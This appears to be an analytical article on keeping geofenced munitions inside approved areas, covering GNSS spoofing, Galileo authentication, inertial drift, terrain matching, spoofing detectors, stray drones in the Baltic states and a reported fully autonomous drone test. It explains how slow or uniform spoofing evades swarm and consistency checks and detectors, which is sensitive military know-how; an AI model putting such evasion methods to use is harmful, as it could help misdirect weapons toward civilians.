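The Texas team aimed at one vehicle at a time, but in recent years interference has affected everyone in a region, including armed drones that strayed into the Baltic states. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (2026) uses ships' movements to provide the first global measurement of large-scale GPS spoofing at sea, which displaces the reported positions of many vessels at once. The researchers detected persistent spoofing in the Strait of Hormuz more than a year before the 2026 Iran war caused widespread interference across the Persian Gulf.

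Some spoofing stays in the same waters long enough to map, so a commander relying on a location check could find out about it before approving an attack nearby. The map would be incomplete, because a new transmitter can appear at any time. The affected area is also probably larger for a munition in flight than for a ship, because the munition has a line of sight to transmitters that the horizon or a hill would hide from the ship.

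Regional spoofing can shift receivers by different amounts. *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (Park and Yoo, 2026) explains that when one transmitter sends a full set of counterfeit signals, receivers in different places compute nearly the same position. A receiver further from the transmitter gets all the signals later by the same amount, and the positioning calculation attributes that delay to the receiver's clock.

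When counterfeit signals give every receiver in range the same false position, the location check passes throughout that range if the position is inside the approved area and fails throughout it otherwise. Similarly, camera drones with compulsory no-fly zones may refuse to take off from an empty field if the false position is at an airport many kilometres away. A munition already in flight would have trouble navigating, because its reported position would no longer change as it steered.

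A swarm can use this to detect simple spoofing. If drones that should be 30 metres apart all report the same point, something is wrong. But if every drone has the same offset, the offset cancels out when they compare positions:

(t₁ + d) − (t₂ + d) = t₁ − t₂

The formation looks normal, but the approved area has shifted by the same distance for the whole swarm. Park and Yoo note that no check based only on relative positions can detect a shift that is exactly the same for every drone. They consider such a shift impossible in practice, because the counterfeit signals would have to come from as far away as the satellites. They simulated a way to detect the small distortions that real attacks leave.

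Even if spoofing does not shift every receiver by exactly the same amount, the discrepancy can be small enough to pass as ordinary receiver error. In an earlier experiment that Park and Yoo cite, two spoofed receivers about 10 metres apart kept their relative distance with an average error of 0.97 metres. A swarm that allowed for a few metres of ordinary GPS error would probably have accepted those positions. Requiring several drones' positions to be consistent before any of them arms would not have stopped the check from wrongly permitting them to arm.

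## Ways to confirm position when satellite signals cannot be trusted

Designers can make satellite signals harder to counterfeit, or give a munition a second way to find its position and compare the two results. Each munition flies only once and an army may buy thousands, so equipment that is routine on a fighter jet is often too heavy or expensive for either defence.

### Encrypted military signals

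Each navigation satellite transmits a code, a rapid pattern of ones and zeros. The receiver shifts its own copy of the pattern until the two line up, and the size of the shift gives the signal's travel time. Military patterns come from a secret key, unlike civilian ones, which are public, so a spoofer without the key cannot produce a military pattern that the receiver will accept.

Armies have waited a long time for the newest American version, M-code. The US Air Force launched the first satellite able to broadcast it in 2005, according to the GAO, Congress's auditor. Breaking Defense (2026) reported in July that receivers for ships and aircraft should finish testing by 2027, and that the military may need up to a million M-code receivers. Full deployment has slipped to 2049 or later, according to SatNews' *GAO Report Finds Full Deployment of Secure Military GPS Receivers Delayed* (2026).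 Expendable munitions are unlikely to get the receivers first. Keeping a secret key in them is also difficult, because some will land unexploded in enemy territory and the receiver has to protect its key even when an enemy takes it apart.

Encryption does not prevent replay, because an enemy can pick up genuine signals in one place and rebroadcast them in another without the key. *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing, aka Galileo's Authentication Algorithm Part 3*, on berthub.eu, explains that a receiver that accepts the copies computes the position where the enemy picked them up and treats the extra delay as clock error.

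A receiver with an accurate enough clock could detect the delay, but a cheap munition does not have one. A quartz clock that runs fast or slow by one part in a million is off by 600 microseconds after ten minutes, and a radio signal travels 180 kilometres in 600 microseconds. Even if the receiver corrected 99 per cent of this drift using earlier measurements, the remaining error could still hide a detour of 1.8 kilometres.

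### Galileo's signed messages

Since 24 July 2025 Europe's Galileo satellites have offered a free service called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), which lets civilian receivers check that the data in a signal came from Galileo. A satellite broadcasts its data, m, with a short tag that the system computes from m and a secret key K:

Tag = MAC(K, m)

Nobody can predict the output of the function MAC without the key K, which the satellite broadcasts only after it has sent the data and the tag. The receiver first verifies that K belongs to a chain of keys that Galileo has signed, then recomputes the tag from the stored data and compares it with the tag it received. To forge a matching tag, an attacker would have needed K before its release.

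This works only if the receiver knows roughly what time it is, because anyone can make valid tags with a key that is already public. A munition's crew should be able to meet this requirement easily by setting its clock before launch.

OSNMA is one of the few defences that cost almost nothing. ESA's *Galileo vs. spoofing* (2026) reports that many receivers need only new software to use it, and describes outdoor tests in Norway in which receivers told genuine messages from altered ones. Since December 2025, the European Union has required it in tachographs, which record drivers' hours, in newly registered trucks and buses. Tachographs are comparable to geofenced weapons because the operator of either may want it to register a false position.

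But OSNMA authenticates the satellites' orbit and clock data and not the measured distances, which depend on when each signal arrives. A delay of one microsecond adds 300 metres to a distance without changing the signed message. *GalSAS-SDR-SIM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that many recent attacks on OSNMA rely on this gap. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) acknowledges that the service "does not prevent spoofing" and offers no protection against jamming.

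Galileo's next service, the Signal Authentication Service (SAS), is meant to authenticate the code that receivers use to measure distance. The receiver downloads short encrypted extracts of the code in advance and records the satellite's signal when those extracts are due. When Galileo releases the key, the receiver decrypts the extracts and checks whether they match its recording. A spoofer could not have generated the right code before the key was released, although a fast enough replay of the real signal would still contain it.

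On 3 December 2025, Galileo began testing its Signal Authentication Service (SAS) by encrypting the signals of some satellites, and it planned to extend this to nearly all of them during 2026, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* (2025). In August 2026, Wang and colleagues still described SAS as under development and said they had built a simulator because researchers had few live signals to test.

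Neither service can confirm a position in real time. If the key arrives 30 seconds after the signal, a munition flying at 50 metres per second has travelled 1.5 kilometres by the time it can confirm where it was. It could estimate its current position from the confirmed one using its inertial sensors, which are accurate enough over half a minute, but it could not confirm its latest position before acting on it.

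The terms of use also rule out weapons. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) restricts OSNMA to uses that have "no impact on the safety of human life", unless certified or legally approved systems complement it. It also places both OSNMA and SAS below governmental standards. For defence, it refers users to Galileo's encrypted Public Regulated Service, which authenticates data and distances in real time but is open only to government-approved users.

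### Antennas that detect direction

Genuine signals arrive from satellites spread across the sky, while a spoofer's usually come from one transmitter, often near the horizon. A receiver with several antennas can use this difference. It works out a signal's direction from the slightly different times at which the signal reaches each antenna, then combines the antennas' outputs so that signals from the spoofer's direction cancel out. This arrangement, called a controlled reception pattern antenna (CRPA), works against jamming as well as spoofing.

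berthub.eu describes a simpler test that uses four separate receivers in a square. The receivers report four different positions when the signals are genuine, but the same position when the signals are counterfeits from a single transmitter, as the drones in a spoofed swarm do. Reflections from buildings can trigger a false alarm, and the test relies on all the counterfeit signals coming from one source. The number of directions an antenna array can cancel at once is also limited, generally to one fewer than its number of antennas.

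Size is the main obstacle on a small munition. Engineers usually place the antennas about half a wavelength apart. The main civilian GPS signal, at 1,575 megahertz, has a wavelength of 19 centimetres, so even a square of four antennas needs a plate nearly 20 centimetres across. That is wider than the body of some tube-launched munitions. *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Threats in UAV Navigation* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists payload and computing power among the reasons drones have trouble using large arrays. A bigger weapon can carry an array. Ukrainian military intelligence found a CRPA on the Geran-5 K5-K, a four-metre Russian jet-powered attack drone.

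### How fast inertial navigation drifts

An enemy cannot jam or spoof inertial navigation from a distance, but its errors grow quickly, because the munition adds up accelerations to get its velocity and then adds up the velocity to get its position. If an accelerometer always reads too high by a constant bias b, the velocity error after t seconds is bt and the position error is:

½bt²

An accelerometer bias of 0.00981 m/s², a thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity, gives a position error of about 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten minutes.

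Gyroscopes, which measure turns, can be worse. If the munition misjudges which way is down, it mistakes part of gravity for sideways acceleration. When a gyroscope drifts at a steady rate ω, in radians per second, the misjudged angle grows as ωt, and adding up the resulting false acceleration twice gives a position error of about gωt³/6. The table compares the accelerometer above with a gyroscope that drifts by 10 degrees an hour:

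| Time since the last good fix | Error from the accelerometer | Error from the gyroscope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 18 m | 17 m |
| 2 minutes | 71 m | 137 m |
| 5 minutes | 441 m | 2.1 km |
| 10 minutes | 1.8 km | 17 km |

A munition might lose its satellite fix while patrolling just inside a fence 500 metres from a village. If its accelerometer's error carries it towards the village, it could be over the first houses after 5 minutes and 19 seconds while still computing that it is inside the fence. A 50-metre safety margin would cover this error for the first 101 seconds. A margin that grew with time would reach 1.8 kilometres after ten minutes. Applied to every side of a ten-kilometre square, it would leave 42 of the 100 square kilometres usable, and allowing for the gyroscope's error as well would leave none.

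Position error falls in proportion to accelerometer bias. An accelerometer with a hundredth of the bias would put the position only 18 metres out after ten minutes, but an inertial unit of that quality can cost more than a cheap munition. Software can also estimate the bias during flight by comparing the inertial position with satellite fixes, then subtract it. This works well as long as the fixes are genuine. If spoofing began before the munition switched to inertial navigation, its starting position is false and its bias estimate may be too.

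Zeng and colleagues conclude that inertial sensors and cameras can carry a drone through short gaps, but only satellite navigation gives precise positions over long periods. Their survey includes camera systems that track the drone's movement from one image to the next. Like inertial sensing, this method accumulates error, which a camera can remove by recognising a known place.

### Matching the ground below

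Long before drones, cruise missiles compared the ground beneath them with stored maps. TERCOM measures terrain heights along a strip of ground and finds the matching strip on a map. It works in darkness and most weather but works poorly over flat land, where heights vary little. DSMAC, used on the American Tomahawk missile, compares camera images with stored pictures.

An image-matching computer tries the camera picture at many positions on the stored one and scores each fit. A common score is the correlation:

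C = Σ(p − p̄)(q − q̄) / √(Σ(p − p̄)² × Σ(q − q̄)²)

Here p is the brightness of each point in the camera image, q is that of the corresponding point in the stored image, and p̄ and q̄ are their averages. A perfect match scores 1, and unrelated pictures score near 0. The position with the highest score becomes the new fix if that score is high enough and clearly better than the others.

Over snow or open water, every point is about as bright as the average, so p − p̄ is close to zero and the score depends mostly on random noise. Fog and darkness also remove contrast. A flood, a felled forest or a new warehouse changes p but not q, and shelling can do this to a whole town. In rows of similar fields, several wrong positions may score nearly as well as the right one.

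Russia has put terrain-matching navigation on its long-range attack drones. On 5 October 2026, Ukraine's military intelligence service, HUR, described a system called Susanin on the Geran-4 and a new version of the Geran-5. The new Geran-5 uses it alongside satellite and inertial navigation. The crew loads images of the route before launch. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said ordinary Google images are good enough for basic orientation, according to NV's *Russian Geran-4 and Geran-5 gain terrain-matching navigation* (2026). Russia had already used similar technology on smaller drones, including the Lancet loitering munition.

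*Geran-5 K5-K and Russia's Bet on Susanin Jamming-Resistant Navigation* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) gives the fullest account, drawing partly on Russian Telegram channels. The drone looks for matches at planned checkpoints. If it finds none at one checkpoint, it continues on inertial navigation to the next. Planners favour straight lines and sharp contrasts in cities, and roads, power lines and rivers on plains. They schedule no corrections in the middle of lakes, steppe or desert. Russian sources claim accuracy within a few metres, but the figure deserves caution because they have an interest in advertising the weapon.

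Kryzhanivska describes Susanin as mainly a daytime system, but the drone HUR examined had a dual-band camera, and Ukrainian officials are not relying on darkness for protection. An adviser to Ukraine's president warned that the country may have to consider turning off road lights if camera-guided drones attack in large numbers at night, according to Stanovych (2026) in *Russia's newer Geran attack drones already carry cameras that read the ground*. Russia is also studying navigation by the Earth's magnetic field, which would not depend on light.

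Cost is no longer a serious objection to image matching. The K5-K runs Susanin on a small Chinese computer comparable to a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's board. Storage is not a problem either, since a black-and-white picture of a ten-kilometre square at one metre per pixel takes up about 100 megabytes.

The system would still have to do more for a geofence than it does for the Geran. Planners choose the Geran's route partly for its landmarks, while a loitering munition may fly anywhere in its area, including over parts without landmarks. But a village has plenty of edges and contrasts, so the camera may work best close to the people the fence is meant to protect.

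Image matching also tends to fail more safely than satellite navigation. Smoke or camouflage can prevent a match, but to create a false match, an enemy would have to make one piece of countryside look like another. This advantage is smaller if the munition uses its satellite position to decide which part of the map to search, as Kryzhanivska reports that Susanin does. A false position several kilometres away would start the search in the wrong place. The munition would most likely find no match, but among similar fields it could find a wrong one that seems to confirm the spoofed position.

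### Detecting spoofing from the drone's own readings

Software can look for signs of spoofing without new hardware. A sudden change in signal strength or a jump in position that the aircraft could not have made is suspicious. If GPS reports a new location and BeiDou, the Chinese system, does not, one of them is wrong. According to berthub.eu, few ordinary receivers are likely to make such checks thoroughly, because manufacturers seldom add features that customers don't know they need.

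Researchers have increasingly turned to machine learning to detect spoofing. *Researchers test AI to detect GPS spoofing in drones* (Harrison, 2026) describes how Alegbeleye, Kim and colleagues at East Texas A&M University compared eight AI models on a public dataset of 96 real drone flights, 42 normal and 54 under controlled spoofing. Some attacks gave the drone a fixed false location, and others gave it false coordinates that changed over time. The team kept 22 whole flights aside for testing, so that no model could score well by recognising a flight from its training.

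The models received no GPS data, only the drone's speed, direction and timing. They presumably succeed because the autopilot reacts to a false position, which changes how the drone moves. Models already trained on other time-series data performed best. One of them, Chronos, used only 10 consecutive readings and scored 97.5 per cent on a measure that combines the share of abnormal sequences it caught with the share of its alerts that were correct.

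That is a strong result from very little data, but it would not guarantee reliable alarms. Suppose a detector catches 97.5 per cent of spoofed sequences and wrongly flags 2.5 per cent of normal ones. Nearly every alarm is correct if half the sequences are spoofed, but about 72 per cent are false if only one in a hundred is. Each false alarm could block a legitimate strike. The 22 test flights also came from the same dataset as the training flights, and the team has not yet tested the detector on a drone in flight.

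Other studies report similar scores. Inderscience's *I'm UAV, fly me* (2026) reports that a method called GTF-MAD reached 99.71 per cent on a comparable measure when detecting biased sensor readings on a quadrotor, in tests that included both slow and sudden attacks. There is less evidence on how quickly detectors react to slow attacks. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026), a study of cars, measured the delay on a recording in which spoofing began only twice, and presents those figures as illustrative.

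### Why slow spoofing is hardest to detect

Most drones combine satellite and inertial readings. At each satellite update, the software predicts the drone's position from its inertial sensors and calculates the gap, r, between the predicted and reported positions. It then compares r²/S with a threshold, where S is the variance in r expected from ordinary errors. A jump of several kilometres fails this test. When the gap is small, the software accepts the reported position and moves its estimate towards it.

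A slow shift keeps the gap between the predicted and reported positions small. Each accepted fix pulls the estimate a little further from the truth, so the next prediction starts from the wrong place. The software may also treat the steady pull as accelerometer bias and correct for it, after which the inertial sensors appear to agree with the false signals.

A designer could run a second inertial estimate that ignores the satellites and compare it with the first. But with the accelerometer above, ordinary drift reaches 1.8 kilometres in ten minutes, and a lower alarm threshold would cause false alarms. The test therefore has to tolerate a spoofed shift of up to 1.8 kilometres, more than three times the distance from the fence to the village. Comparing the estimates over a single minute allows a much tighter limit, but a slow spoofed shift is also much smaller over a minute.

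*Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (2026) tested detectors against conventional attacks and then against attacks designed to stay within the limits of the consistency test. It measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attacked stretch of flight a higher suspicion score than a normal one, so 0.50 is no better than guessing. AUROC fell from nearly 1.0 for the conventional attacks to between 0.50 and 0.56 for the others. The share of attacked flights that a neural-network detector flagged fell from about 100 per cent to between 10 and 15 per cent.

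These figures are a reason to discount high scores from datasets in which the attacker did not try to avoid the detector, because attackers in war will adapt. *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing* (Panda and Guo, 2025) uses a different signal, abrupt changes in the navigation software's own estimates of how well its actions will turn out. The paper also warns that many existing detectors react to harmless changes in flying conditions, so making a detector more sensitive can also cause more false alarms.

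Matching images of the ground to stored reference images gives a position fix that does not depend on satellite signals. The error of a good match does not grow with flight time, so a match can reveal a slow shift in the satellite-derived position once the shift exceeds that error. The munition must be over recognisable ground for this to work.

### When the sources disagree

Suppose the satellite receiver places the munition 300 metres inside the approved area, and the camera places it 400 metres outside. Both are normally accurate to within a few metres, so at least one is wrong. The munition may have no link to an operator, so its designers must decide beforehand whether it should use one of the sources or treat its position as unknown.

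Relying on the source that is harder to fake, usually the camera, is sensible if the image match is strong and the stored picture is recent, but the match will be wrong if the munition has mistaken one field for another. A majority vote among three sources may be safer, but only if the sources are independent. If spoofed fixes have been correcting the inertial system for ten minutes, it will agree with the satellite receiver, and the two will outvote a camera that is right.

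Treating the position as unknown avoids having to guess which source is correct. According to berthub.eu, detecting spoofing "effectively turns spoofing into jamming", which is a much easier problem. The drawback is that an enemy can deprive the munition of a usable position without producing a convincing false one. A crude fake signal that disagrees with the camera is enough. An outdated photograph can have the same effect with no enemy involved.

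## Armed drones diverted into the Baltic states and Finland

Ukraine's strikes on oil ports and refineries in northwestern Russia provide the best field evidence of armed drones leaving their intended area. Between August 2025 and November 2026, dozens of Ukrainian drones crossed into Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Finland. At least two exploded, one in an Estonian field and one at a Latvian oil depot. Officials mostly blame Russian jamming and spoofing.

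These drones are simpler than loitering munitions because they fly a planned route to a fixed target, but a geofence on either would rely on the same kind of position estimate.

### Where the drones came down

Early on 24 August 2025, a drone exploded in Tartu County in southern Estonia, about 80 kilometres from the Russian border. A farmer found the wreckage and a crater, according to TWZ's *Stray Drone Striking Estonia Highlights Dangers Of Rapidly Expanding Long-Range War*. Ukraine attacked a gas plant at the Russian port of Ust-Luga that day, and another drone crashed on the Russian side of Lake Peipus, which lies between Russia and Estonia. Estonian surveillance did not detect the drone that reached Tartu County. An Estonian expert said in Baltic News' *Estonia to learn drone defense from Ukraine after airspace breach* that the border with Latvia had no sensors because nobody considered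 it dangerous.

Another drone crashed in southern Lithuania on 23 March 2026 without appearing on Lithuanian radar, according to *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones*, an analysis by the Warsaw research institute OSW. Two days later, one crashed in Latvia and one hit the chimney of Estonia's Auvere power plant, two kilometres from the Russian border.

On 29 March two drones crashed near Kouvola in southern Finland. One had an unexploded warhead, according to *Finnish police say stray Ukrainian drone carried warhead* (Inayatullah, 2026). Police were still investigating whether the other had detonated, The Nightly reported in *Stray Ukrainian drone that fell in Finland had an ‘unexploded warhead'*. Finnish fighter jets had tracked a drone but held fire because of the risk of collateral damage, according to Euromaidan Press' *Finland confirms Ukrainian drone in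 its airspace* (2026). Border guards found another armed drone on a frozen lake near Parikkala, and officers destroyed it in a controlled explosion, Particle News reported in *Estonia and Finland Confirm Stray Ukrainian Drones as NATO Jets Respond*.

Three drones entered Latvia from Russia on 7 May. Just Security's *Ukrainian Drone Incursions into Baltic States* reports that one exploded at an oil depot 40 kilometres from the border, damaging empty tanks and starting a small fire. Another crashed in a field, and the third flew out again. Livingstone (2026) writes in *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* that the drone at the depot exploded on impact. Its warhead was therefore almost certainly armed when it reached a site Ukraine did not want to attack.

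On 19 May, a drone entered southeastern Estonia from Russia at about noon. A Romanian F-16 on a NATO training flight shot it down with a single missile at 12:14, the first time a NATO jet had shot down a drone over the Baltic states. *NATO planes down suspected Ukrainian drone over Estonia* (Hallam, 2026) reports that Latvia's government collapsed the same month in an argument over its handling of stray drones.

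French jets shot down another drone over Latvia on 8 June, according to Xinhua's *Ukraine, Baltic countries deepen drone cooperation amid airspace concerns* (2026). UNITED24 Media's *Russia Is Redirecting Ukrainian Drones Into NATO Airspace* reported that Latvian authorities blamed Russian electronic warfare for the drone's arrival.

On 1 September around a dozen drones approached Estonia during a large Ukrainian attack. Myronyshena (2026), in *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks*, describes one that flew towards the border city of Narva and then turned back into Russia. Another crossed into southeastern Estonia about half an hour later, but neither crashed in the country.

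At least four drones strayed over the Baltic states on the night of 10 November, while Ukraine was attacking Ust-Luga again. One drone alert covered Kaunas, a Lithuanian city of about 300,000 people (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*). NATO pilots twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone over Lithuania (Euronews, 2026, *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone*). Another drone flew over Lithuania and Latvia before it entered Estonia near the village of Krabi.

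On 27 November a drone briefly crossed into Latvia. The Latvian military launched an interceptor drone, which returned without identifying where the first drone had come from, according to Cole (2026, *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*).

### How many strayed

Martin Herem, Estonia's defence minister, gave the fullest count in December. According to Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026), 39 Ukrainian drones had entered Estonian airspace on 12 days, and six had fallen in Estonia. Most of the 39 stayed for only minutes. Herem said that over the same period Ukraine had sent thousands of drones against Russian targets near Estonia.

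If "thousands" means 2,000 to 10,000, then 0.4 to 2 per cent of the drones entered Estonia, and at most 0.3 per cent fell there. In *Baltic Drone incidents and Russian Narratives*, Marek Kohv also stresses how few strayed, though he puts the number launched in the hundreds. But even at a rate of 1 per cent, an army that launches 5,000 drones over a long campaign should expect about 50 to cross into a neighbouring country.

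The true number of strays is probably higher. Estonian radar detects objects below 100 metres only intermittently, and when somebody found wreckage near Aakre on 24 August 2026, the authorities could not work out when the drone had arrived. Herem's figure also covers only one country. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *At least 24 drone incidents recorded in Baltic states* (2026) counted 15 incidents across all three Baltic states by 21 May, compared with nine in all of 2025. Those totals probably include some Russian drones, such as the two that entered Lithuania in July 2025.

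Border crossings are also a poor measure of how many drones lost their way. Herem's count excludes any drone that drifted east into Russian forest or that Russian air defences shot down before it reached Estonia. The share of drones whose position estimate failed could be many times the share that entered Estonia.

### What sent them off course

Russian interference is the likeliest cause of most of the incidents, but governments have kept much of the evidence secret. For individual drones, the official findings are thin:

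| Incident | What officials reported | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Tartu County, August 2025 | A "very preliminary" estimate that Russian jamming diverted a Ukrainian drone | TWZ |
| Kouvola, 29 March 2026 | Kyiv had not directed any drone towards Finland | The Nightly |
| Estonia, 19 May | Heavy Russian spoofing and jamming at the time | Hallam |
| Latvia, 8 June | Russian electronic warfare brought the drone in | UNITED24 Media |
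| Krabi, 11 November | No confirmed explanation | Daily Baltic |
| Latvia, 27 November | Origin not identified | Cole |

OSW considers Russian electronic warfare the likely cause of the crashes on 23 and 25 March. In a June interview with Channel 24, *Маємо свої плани* (2026), Hanno Pevkur, then Estonia's defence minister, also blamed it for the stray drones but admitted that this was not known for certain.

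The timing of the interference supports the official view. Reuters' *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says* (2026) reports that interference near Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Lithuania and Poland, spikes during Ukrainian drone attacks. Online bus timetables in the Lithuanian port of Klaipėda then stop working because they rely on GPS. Darius Kuliešius, deputy head of Lithuania's communications regulator, told Reuters that Russia had increased the number of its spoofing antennas in Kaliningrad from three in early 2025 to 36 in May 2026. He put their reach at 450 kilometres but did not explain how it was measured. Russia denies interfering with European navigation.

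A range of 450 kilometres is plausible for airliners but much less so for drones flying low. Satellite navigation frequencies travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth limits how far a transmitter on the ground can reach. With heights h₁ and h₂ in metres, the greatest distance in kilometres between a transmitter and a receiver is about:

d = 4.1(√h₁ + √h₂)

An antenna 100 metres up can reach a drone at the same height from about 82 kilometres away. An aircraft 450 kilometres away would have to fly at about 10 kilometres to pick up the same antenna's signal. Pevkur told an Estonian newspaper in 2025 that the stray drones fly very low to avoid Russian detection. Auvere is more than 550 kilometres from Kaliningrad, so if spoofing or jamming sent a drone into its chimney, the signals probably came from somewhere closer than Kaliningrad. The Lithuanian count is good evidence that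 Russia has invested heavily in spoofing, but it doesn't show what happened to any particular drone.

Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said in March that Ukrainian intelligence had found that Russia deliberately steers the drones across the border (Krychkovska and Oliynyk, 2026, *Russia is deliberately directing Ukrainian drones into Baltic states*). Lithuania made a similar accusation in May. Kohv thinks claims of systematic takeovers are "likely exaggerated" and considers ordinary navigation errors under interference more plausible in most cases. Christina Hayward of the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, allows for both possibilities (Newswav, *How Ukraine and Russia's drone war spread into Europe*).

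Kohv's view is more convincing on the public evidence. Ust-Luga is only about 32 kilometres from Estonia, and the drones' route from Ukraine runs close to the Baltic borders, so a defender who only pushes drones away from the port will send some over the border by accident. The Texas spoofing tests also found that steering a drone precisely is much harder than throwing it off course. A deliberate plot would also be a convenient explanation for Ukraine, which has had to apologise to its allies. A few diversions could still have been deliberate even if most were accidental, and Russia has certainly used the incidents in its propaganda.

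Drones that stray by accident mostly come down in fields and lakes because most of the region is fields, lakes and forest, but an enemy who could choose where they went might send them into a town. Estonia's foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, raised this fear in May, according to Hourani's *Estonia tells Kyiv to tighten drone control*.

Some European officials wondered whether the drones were autonomous and had picked the wrong targets themselves. Schifrin and Kopelev, of PBS News, asked Latvia's foreign minister, Baiba Braže, about this on 21 May. She replied that the two drones examined were not of that type and that further details were classified, so outsiders cannot check her answer.

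Besides interference, Herem lists human or technical mistakes in setting the route and physical damage from Russian air defences as possible causes. The 39 entries are clustered on 12 days, possibly because strong interference on a single night affected many drones at once. The clustering could also come from a mistake in a route that several drones shared, or from Ukraine launching many drones on the same night.

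### When Ukraine diverted Russian drones

Ukraine has also diverted Russian drones, on a larger scale. In late 2024 the Institute for the Study of War reported that Russia had launched 110 Shahed attack drones and decoys in one night and that Ukrainian electronic warfare had forced 50 of them off course. According to Litnarovych's summary of the findings, *Ukraine Uses Electronic Warfare to Force Shahed Drones to Deviate*, the share of drones "lost" in this way had risen from 22 per cent in October to 45 per cent. Litnarovych also cites a Le Monde report that Ukraine altered the satellite coordinates the drones received to send the drones back towards Russia and Belarus.

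A week earlier, 38 Russian drones had entered Belarus in a single night, according to Hajun, an independent Belarusian monitoring group. That is almost as many as Estonia counted in all of 2026. Russia had no reason to send armed drones into an allied country, and the Belarusian air force scrambled aircraft in response.

Given these figures, it is hard to treat Estonia's low percentage as a general failure rate. Interference can divert close to half the drones in an attack, and how many of those enter a third country depends largely on where that country's border runs. The 45 per cent figure also includes decoys as well as armed drones, and a drone that disappears from radar may not have followed a false position.

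### Destroying a drone that leaves its course

In May 2026 Pevkur suggested that Ukraine could build "kill switches" into its drones, which would destroy a drone automatically or by remote command if it went off course. Euromaidan Press' *Estonia tells Ukraine to control its own drones* reports that Pevkur and the Ukrainian defence minister had already discussed such systems.

It is not publicly known whether Ukraine adopted the idea. A Ukrainian official spoke of "daily contact" with the Baltic states about preventing incidents but would not describe the measures, according to Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies*. The declaration Ukraine and Estonia signed on 9 June covers air defence, industry and exchange of experience, according to President of Ukraine's *Ukraine and Estonia Signed the Joint Declaration* (2026). Pevkur described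 a further agreement, signed on 7 July, as a deal on defence capability and industrial cooperation, according to ERR News' *Estonia–Ukraine drone deal implementation 'begins immediately'*.

The drone that crossed Lithuania and Latvia on its way to Krabi in November, which Herem counted as Ukrainian, evidently did not destroy itself when it left its course. Either it had no self-destruct mechanism or the mechanism did not work. Other Ukrainian drones may have one, but Estonia's figures would not include any that destroyed themselves over Russia.

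The mechanism would work best on a jammed drone, which can detect that it has no satellite fix. Suppose the drone is flying parallel to a border 20 kilometres away, with inertial sensors as poor as those in the earlier drift table. If both errors push it towards the border, it could get there in just over ten minutes. A timer that destroyed the drone after eight minutes without a fix would stop it from crossing, provided nothing else was also pushing it towards the border.

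Destroying each drone as soon as it lost its position fix would deprive Ukraine of drones that would have recovered. Suppose that out of 1,000 drones, 400 lose their fix at some point, 300 of those would still reach their targets, and ten would stray into a neighbouring country. Destroying all 400 would prevent the ten strays but also the 300 strikes. A timer or better sensors would save many of those strikes, but wide and prolonged jamming could still defeat a whole attack.

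A spoofed drone is much harder to catch because its autopilot steers to keep the false position on the planned route. The drone may be over Latvia while its reported position is approaching Ust-Luga, so neither an automatic check nor a remote operator watching that position would trigger the mechanism.

The operator could instead rely on a warning from Estonian or Latvian radar, but the radar would have to detect a low-flying drone, and somebody would have to identify it and pass on the warning. The operator's command would then have to reach the drone over hundreds of kilometres and through jamming. Most stray drones stay in Estonian airspace for only minutes, so there would seldom be time to do all this.

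Spoofing could also make the mechanism destroy the wrong drones. A crude counterfeit signal that moved the reported position by 100 kilometres would make a drone on course appear to have left it. The mechanism would then give Russia a way to destroy Ukrainian drones by radio. Image matching would help with both problems where the terrain allows it.

Even when the self-destruct mechanism works, the debris lands close to where the drone broke up. Ignoring air resistance, wreckage from a drone flying at 50 metres per second at a height of 100 metres lands about 225 metres further on. At that speed, a drone covers the two kilometres from the Russian border to Auvere in 40 seconds. To keep debris out of Estonia, it would have to destroy itself before the border, with a margin larger than its position error. Ust-Luga is 32 kilometres from Estonia, which leaves room for a buffer strip several kilometres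 wide.

A drone that destroys itself by setting off its warhead in the air scatters fragments, but it doesn't leave an unexploded warhead like the one in Finland. If it cuts its engine instead, the warhead falls with the drone and may explode on impact unless the design also disarms it. Either method is less dangerous over Lake Peipus or the Gulf of Finland. A designer could have the drone wait until it was over water or forest, but a spoofed drone might compute that it was over a lake when it was over a town.

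## What autonomous weapons have done in the areas set for them

The Ukrainian drones that strayed into the Baltic states were flying to fixed targets. Some newer drones select their own targets on arrival, so choosing the area may be the last decision a person makes about the strike. Public evidence of how such weapons behave comes mainly from one Ukrainian test and two Russian attacks, all in Ukraine.

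### Ten quadcopters near Bakhmut

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told a reporter about a test about two years earlier near the cities of Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) describes drones set to destroy anything in a given area. According to SOFX's *Ukraine's AI-Powered 'Terminator' Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026), ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode", in which onboard software found and attacked targets. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. The drones had no link to an operator, so nobody could watch or intervene.

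No camera recorded the attacks. Operators later flew piloted drones over the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck", and investigators concluded that the autonomous drones were responsible. That inference would be reasonable if someone had surveyed the same ground shortly before and nothing else had struck it in between, but the published accounts mention no such survey. Artillery or piloted drones could also have killed the soldiers and destroyed the truck.

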